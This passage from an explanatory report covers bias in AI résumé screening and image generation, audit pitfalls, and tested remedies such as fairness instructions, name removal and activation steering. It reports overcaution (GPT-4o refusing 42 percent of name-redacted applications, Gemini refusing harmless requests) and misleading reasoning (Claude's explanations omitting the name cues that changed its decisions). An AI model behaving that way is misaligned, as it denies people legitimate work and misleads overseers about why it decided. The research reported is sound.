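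Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on shortlists. In each run, the model chose four of ten résumés for interview. The ten came from five candidates, each of whom appeared once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model. They report that applicants who used the evaluating model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting.

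The effect may be larger than that wording suggests, because the underlying chart subtracts the human percentage from the AI percentage. If these are percentages of the interview places, a 60-point gap means that AI-written résumés got 3.2 of the four places on average and human-written ones got 0.8, so applicants who used AI were four times as likely to get an interview. But half the résumés in the pool were AI-written by design. In a real pool where nearly everyone uses AI, most applicants would gain little from it, and the few who write their own résumés would be at a disadvantage.

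Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text lowered GPT-4o's score from 82 to 61 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Letting two small models vote alongside each of the three main models lowered the scores to between 23 and 30 percent. The second result calls for caution because even two voters choosing at random would halve both the main model's preference and its ability to recognize a better résumé.

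### When this becomes a disadvantage for a group

A preference for AI-written text disadvantages a group when its members use AI less or use weaker tools. A paired audit that changes only the name would not detect this, because the preference itself doesn't favor men or women and would benefit Emily's AI-written résumé and a man's equally. Xu and colleagues mention socioeconomic and linguistic groups. For gender, Chatoo says women adopt AI at rates 20 percent lower than men, and Pringle cites a working paper by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School that puts the gap at about 25 percent.

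Suppose a screening program passes 50 percent of applicants whose résumés an AI wrote and 30 percent of equally qualified applicants who wrote their own:

| Share of the group that uses AI | Share of the group that passes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 42% |
| 45% | 39% |
| 10% | 32% |

If 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women use AI, women's pass rate is 93 percent of men's. As a result, 3 in every 100 women lose an interview, but the gap is well within the four-fifths rule. If only 10 percent of a group uses AI, its pass rate is 76 percent of men's, which violates the rule. A large preference for AI text therefore produces a large gap only when the groups' AI use differs a lot. The preference could also help a disadvantaged group, for instance if people applying in a second language use AI more than others.

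If Chatoo's result holds up, a woman could be at a disadvantage whether or not she uses AI to write her résumé. A program might score her résumé lower if she writes it herself, and a person who learns that she used AI might trust her less.

### Tests of two recruitment platforms

The models Xu and colleagues tested were not finished recruitment products. Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two finished products, Manatal and Talenteria, using free trials in early 2026, and published the results that July in *Humanless Resources?*. One staff member applied to ten identical listings for a legal officer, and another applied to ten identical listings for a technologist.

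The same CV got different scores for the same job. On Talenteria, the legal officer's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. With a cutoff of 6, the legal officer would have passed or failed by chance. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, identical scripted answers for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher on both platforms, even though they contained unfilled gaps, including one where the technologist's degree should have been. The way the CVs were made explains this more simply than the preference Xu and colleagues found. Privacy International pasted the whole job listing into ChatGPT and asked for a CV based on it (*Technical Annex*, 2026), while the staff members' own CVs were bare lists of education and jobs. A program that looks for words from the listing would score the ChatGPT version higher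 whoever had written it.

Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and does not replace them. It has since moved to a newer model and lets recruiters override the scores. Manatal did not reply.

Privacy International did not compare demographic groups, so its tests are not evidence of discrimination, but they show why one score per name is not enough to detect it. If the same CV scores 5.5 under the name Emily and 7.2 under the name James, the whole difference could be noise. Judging by the spread of the ten legal officer scores, an auditor would need roughly 120 submissions under each name to reliably detect an average gap of 0.2 points.

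### When auditors misread a face or a name

Auditors add errors of their own when they have to decide which group a picture or a name belongs to. A generated carpenter has no actual gender, so the most an auditor can record is how the figure looks to a viewer or a labeling program. If the program makes more mistakes with one group, the count will be wrong:

measured share of women = true share of women × share of women labeled correctly + true share of men × share of men mislabeled as women

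Suppose a program correctly labels 90 percent of the women and 98 percent of the men in a set of pictures, judged by what careful viewers would agree on. If 50 of 100 pictures show women and the rest show men, the program will count 46 women, and an auditor will report a bias toward men that isn't there. If 55 show women, it will count about 50, and the auditor will miss a real imbalance.

An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the formula, but the rates may change with the occupation. The research on everyday photographs found that a program can guess gender from the surroundings alone. A labeling program might take a tool belt as a sign of a man and a nurse's uniform as a sign of a woman, and so mislabel 10 percent of female carpenters and 10 percent of male nurses. If a generator drew equal numbers of men and women in each job, these errors alone would make 55 percent of the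 carpenters appear to be men and 55 percent of the nurses appear to be women. Checking the labeling program against portraits would not reveal the problem, so people need to label a sample from each occupation, preferably from faces cropped to hide the clothing and background. Programs that score how well a picture matches its prompt can have a similar bias.

When auditors guess race from names, their mistakes more often hide a bias. Suppose an employer rejects Black applicants 10 percentage points more often than white applicants. An auditor studies equal numbers of each, guesses their race from their names, and gets 20 percent of each group wrong. Each guessed group then includes both Black and white applicants, so the measured gap shrinks to 6 points. Surnames alone are especially unreliable. In the lists that Wilson and colleagues used, Johnson and Williams appear as both Black and white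 surnames.

The researchers therefore added student group memberships to the résumés, such as treasurer of a Black student union. The white candidates' groups did not mention race, because the researchers worried that a white student group would suggest white supremacism. A membership signals race much more clearly than a name does, but it changes what the audit measures, since a reader might react to the membership rather than to the person's race. An auditor who wants to know how a recruiter treats ordinary applicants may have to use a more ambiguous signal, such as a name, and test enough applications to make up for the ambiguity.

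## Which remedies have been tested, and how well do they work?

If the joinery firm finds that its screening program favors one group, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. The firm can also delete the applicants' names. Only the company that runs a product can rewrite users' requests before they reach the model, and some remedies require access to the model's internal numbers or its training data.

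### Telling a model to be fair

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models in the role of a hiring manager. The work began as a 2024 thesis, so the models are old, and they include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which ran ChatGPT at the time. Each model read 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and was asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women slightly less money.

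The researchers tried asking the model to give a reason for its answer and telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither instruction reduced bias consistently. GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly by candidates' pronouns without the diversity instruction, but they differed clearly with it. The instruction may have given the model conflicting aims, since "diversity" could mean hiring more women and "unbiased" could mean ignoring gender.

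Asking the models for reasons also cut the share of candidates they hired by 15 to 26 percent, and by 34 to 40 percent when the prompt already contained the diversity sentence. An employer who checked only the gap between men and women would not notice this drop.

The study's measure of bias doesn't reliably show how much either remedy helped, because it depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap. The measure is 1 minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If a model hires 52 percent of women and 48 percent of men, the bias score is about 0.58 with 200 answers for each group and 0.99 with 2,000.

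*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese experiment described earlier, tested an instruction to disregard name and gender. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a 10-point scale without the instruction and 0.14 points higher with it, a reduction small enough to be chance. The researchers tried only one wording, but the Bocconi study of AI-written résumés found the same with a different one.

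### Why a fairness instruction can pass a test and fail in use

Earlier studies had found that anti-bias instructions worked well. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether these instructions still worked in more realistic prompts. They used 111 real IT résumés and four anti-bias statements, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

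With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates stayed below about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a real company's name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, leaving the anti-bias statements in place. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favor of Black candidates. With a description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favored Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points. The models also favored women over men, usually by less.

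The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity. One such phrase, the mention of people from all backgrounds in Meta's description, might have prompted the models to favor some of those people.

The company details may have exposed a preference that the simple test could not detect, rather than created one. This simpler explanation fits part of the result. With the simple prompt, the four open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With the realistic prompt, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87 to 40 percent, so far more candidates were near the cutoff, where a slight preference can change the answer. Whether the details exposed the preference or created it, an employer should test a fairness instruction at the acceptance rate it will use.

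Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for a short explanation and also found no reliable benefit, as the gaps between groups shrank in some models and grew in others.

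The explanations don't help an employer detect the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. The model's reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of these cases. For one résumé, its reasoning described a long military technology career as transferable experience when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, and as too far from modern technology work when the candidate was named Todd Baker.

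### Hiding names and other clues

An employer can remove the name from a résumé instead of asking the model to ignore it. This worked in the Japanese experiment, but it had to, because the résumés differed only in the name. The result doesn't show that removing names is enough when real applicants differ in other ways.

The automatic filter replaced each name with a placeholder. GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42 percent of the filtered applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety rules. A firm that automates this step needs to check what happens to applicants whose applications receive no score.

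Tan and colleagues tested what remains after the name is gone. They wrote 100 résumés for real job listings in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with the same qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. The models identified the candidate's gender and ethnicity from these details almost perfectly. The languages were enough to reveal ethnicity. Gender took several clues together, and one model's accuracy improved as the researchers added each kind:

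| Details in the résumé | Score for identifying gender (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Plus activities | 0.77 |
| Plus volunteering | 0.86 |
| Plus hobbies | 0.98 |

Résumés with clues suggesting Chinese or white men tended to rank highest, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women usually ranked near the bottom. In comparisons between each résumé and a version without the clues, the groups with the highest and lowest win rates differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

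Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details, so an ordinary résumé would probably reveal less. Some of the details could also be relevant to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But in another test that changed only the stated language, the version suggesting a Chinese candidate still won most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language. The joinery firm could delete hobbies and languages without losing much, but it has to keep the descriptions of past work. The Bocconi researchers' program could guess gender from the wording of AI-written résumés even after they had removed every direct reference to it.

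*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested both remedies together on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The researchers removed names and contact details and instructed the models, in capital letters, not to judge candidates by protected characteristics. Across the nine language models, the selection rate for the least-selected racial group was still between 64 and 81 percent of the rate for the most-selected group, and only one model met the four-fifths rule.

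The applicants were real, and their qualifications may have differed between groups, so the ratios don't show that the models would treat two equally qualified candidates differently. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that its own model did far better, with a lowest ratio of 96 percent and more accurate predictions of who advanced. Recruiters may have seen that model's scores when deciding whom to advance, which would make it look more accurate.

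### Rewriting a request for a picture

A prompt for a picture of a carpenter has no name to remove, so developers of image generators have tried adding information instead. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts that described a person without stating race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company did not give the percentages, so the increase could have been from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96.

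OpenAI did not explain the technique either. NBC News' *No quick fix* reported that outside testers suspected the software was adding words such as "female" or "Asian" to prompts at random.

The company was more open about the next version. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrote each request into a more detailed prompt, and that OpenAI had tuned the rewriting to describe more varied people. Without this step, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. The procedure works like this:

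1. The user types "a portrait of a veterinarian".
2. ChatGPT checks whether the request leaves the person's group open.
3. If it does, ChatGPT writes a fuller description that includes one, such as "a middle-aged Black man in a white coat".
4. The image model draws the fuller description.

OpenAI scored several designs on how well they followed its rules for rewriting prompts. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding another model to rewrite the prompt a second time raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI gave up most of that improvement and launched the 64.0 version because it was faster and simpler. The scores are useful only for comparing the designs and have no absolute meaning.

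The rewriting sometimes changed what the user had asked for. Early versions added people to scenes that had none and gave human features to things that weren't human. Naming one person's group could also change how another person looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, even though the prompt didn't specify the violinist's race.

### Google's suspension of pictures of people

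In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate, and some of the results were historically inaccurate. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

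Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, does not say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts. Whatever the method, Google needed a rule for when to apply it. The prompt "a firefighter" leaves race and gender open, but "London firefighters in 1900" mostly does not, though neither mentions them. Software that only checks whether a prompt mentions race or gender would treat the two alike.

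### What current image systems do

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the language model. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, the generator drew a more varied range of people than DALL·E 3 in every category OpenAI measured, but biases remained.

OpenAI describes several layers of safety checks for its 2026 systems. *ChatGPT Images 2.0* lists programs that check the request, any picture the user uploads and the finished picture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says that the version released in September builds on the same foundations. Such checks can block a picture that breaks a rule, but they can't correct an imbalance that appears only across many pictures.

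In Balestri's 2026 audit, nearly everyone in the pictures looked white. If Google or OpenAI was still rewriting prompts to vary race, the rewriting had little effect on these pictures.

### Steering an image model toward chosen shares

People who can run an image model themselves can control more directly how often each group appears. Fair Diffusion, a method from 2023, randomly picks a group for each picture, in proportions the user chooses. As the model turns random noise into a picture, the method steers it toward that group as well as toward the prompt. With equal proportions, it steers about half of the pictures of carpenters toward "woman" and half toward "man".

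Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found a weakness in a similar approach, which uses a classifier to push each picture toward its assigned group. The classifier is unreliable until some of the static has gone, and by then some faces already look clearly male or female. Forcing those faces to change often distorted them.

Their alternative, distribution guidance, generates a batch of pictures together and steers only the batch's overall share of each group toward the target. Suppose 80 of 100 half-finished pictures of carpenters look like men, and the target is 50. If the software assigns genders at random, about 40 of the men must become women and 10 of the 20 women must become men, so 50 pictures change when only 30 need to. Distribution guidance mostly changes the faces that are still ambiguous, which are the easiest to alter without damaging the picture.

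Parihar and colleagues estimated the shares with a small classifier, which they trained on the image model's own internal features using only a few thousand labeled examples. They report that the method reduced bias more than the alternatives they tested, both for faces generated without a prompt and for images from Stable Diffusion. The method needs a batch of images, so it can't balance the shares of men and women for an employer who wants only one picture. Any labeling errors the classifier makes also carry over into the balancing.

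Fine-tuning can build the chosen ratio into the model, so users don't have to do anything. The developer repeatedly generates a batch of pictures, has a classifier label them, and adjusts the model so that its pictures come closer to the ratio. This takes more work at the start and requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers learned during training.

Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee the target ratio. The fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Kim and colleagues tested in 2026 was still about 14 percentage points from equal shares, and its balance shifted with the guidance scale.

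Developers can also intervene before training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that removing violent and sexual pictures from the training data made the model generate more images of men and fewer of women. The filters had removed pictures of women at a higher rate, partly because sexual images online show women more often. Developers can correct this by giving the remaining pictures of women more weight. If a filter leaves 480 pictures of men and 400 of women from a set that began with equal numbers, counting each picture of a woman 1.2 times restores the balance. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also made its broadest filters less strict. Both changes undo a bias that the filters added but leave any bias in the original collection.

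### Removing group signals inside a language model

Karvonen and Marks tried something similar for hiring decisions. A language model represents each piece of text in a résumé as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed the models short invented cases about white and Black people and about men and women. For each pair of groups, they calculated the difference between the average activations. This difference gives a direction, and a text's position along it indicates which group the model associates with the text.

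They then moved every text to the midpoint between the groups:

new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about men average +3 along the gender direction and texts about women average −1. The software moves a résumé at +2.5 and one at −0.5 to the midpoint, +1, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. It does this for race and gender, in every layer of the model and for every piece of text, without changing the prompt or the résumé.

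The correction reduced the gaps in the four open models to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. Mistral's race gap had been 11 points. The correction also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The researchers had not used colleges to find the directions, which makes it more likely that the correction acted on the models' general representation of race.

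The table shows two possible side effects. The knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. The acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | Knowledge test, before | Knowledge test, after | Candidates accepted, before | Candidates accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
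| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. If the correction only raised the disadvantaged half of candidates to the level of the other half, the average would rise by half the gap between them. The largest gap they report is about 15 points, so the average would rise by at most about 7.5 points. The correction evidently made this model more lenient as well. Karvonen and Marks also did not test whether the corrected models still picked the best-qualified candidates, which can't be measured with a general knowledge test.

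In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues replicated the bias but did not test the remedy. They tested seven models on résumés from the same research and again found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, mostly in favor of women and Black candidates. An earlier method by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, roughly halved racial bias in two small models by removing internal signals, but it worked poorly when the prompt changed. The newer method transferred much better between prompts, but no independent tests of it are known.

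This remedy requires access to the model's activations. The model's developer could apply it, and so could a recruitment company that runs an open model on its own computers, but an employer who uses a commercial model through a website can't.

### The remedies compared

The table includes remedies from earlier sections. The results come from different tests, so their sizes are not comparable across rows.

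| Remedy | Who can apply it | Result | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore gender or race | Any user | Little or no effect in realistic tests | Can pass a simple test |
| Instruction to favor women | Any user | Raised women's scores by over 20% | Overcorrection |
| Asking for reasons | Any user | No consistent effect | Up to 40% fewer hires |
| Removing names | Employer or platform | Removes the name's own effect | Other clues remain; one model refused 42% of files |
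| Rewriting prompts for pictures | Platform | More varied people | Unrequested changes to the picture |
| Pushing each picture toward a group | Anyone running an open image model | Shares close to the target | Distorted faces |
| Distribution guidance | Anyone running an open image model | Less distortion | Needs a batch of pictures |
| Fine-tuning an image model toward a ratio | Anyone with the model's weights | Still 14 points from equal shares | Shares vary with the guidance scale |
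| Correcting the guidance | Anyone running an open image model | Roughly halved variation between scales | Most of the model's own bias remains |
| Reweighting filtered training data | Developer | Offsets the imbalance from filtering | Leaves the original imbalance |
| Removing internal group signals | Anyone with the model's weights | Gaps of up to 11 points fell below 2.5 | Can change how many candidates pass |
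| Fine-tuning on low-bias advertisements | Developer or customer with fine-tuning access | Bias score 42% lower | The same score selected the examples |
| Bonus for trying different groups | Designer of a hiring agent | Most models sorted groups less than chance | May be unlawful; can cost successful hires |
| Correcting ad delivery | Advertising platform | More even audiences | Fewer people reached for the same money |

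### Equal shares, actual shares or identical treatment

Researchers and companies also disagree about what a remedy should achieve. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to the joinery firm, which has ten interview places. Half the men and 40 percent of the women hold the required certificate, and the certificate holders are otherwise equally good.

| Aim | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Chance for each man | Chance for each woman |
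|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 6% | 25% |
| Same shares as the applicants | 8 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Identical treatment of certificate holders | 8.3 on average | 1.7 on average | 10.4% | 8.3% |

Gao and colleagues argue that a screening program should treat Black and white candidates identically, so they count some later models' preference for Black candidates as a failure, just like GPT-3.5's preference for white ones. Karvonen and Marks judge their correction by the same standard. Identical treatment suits hiring decisions because a paired audit can check for it, but it does nothing about the reasons fewer women hold the certificate.

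Anzenberg and colleagues instead compare selection rates, shown in the second row. In this example, a program that treats every certificate holder alike would have a ratio of 0.80, the limit under the four-fifths rule. The rule is useful for finding a possible problem, but an employer who made the rates equal might have to lower the requirement or favor some applicants over equally qualified ones.

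Generated pictures have no candidates to treat alike, so someone has to choose what share of the people shown should come from each group. In 2022, OpenAI aimed for the diversity of the world's population, which differs from both an equal split and the makeup of any one country's carpenters. A year later, it acknowledged that its chosen mix might not match any culture or region.
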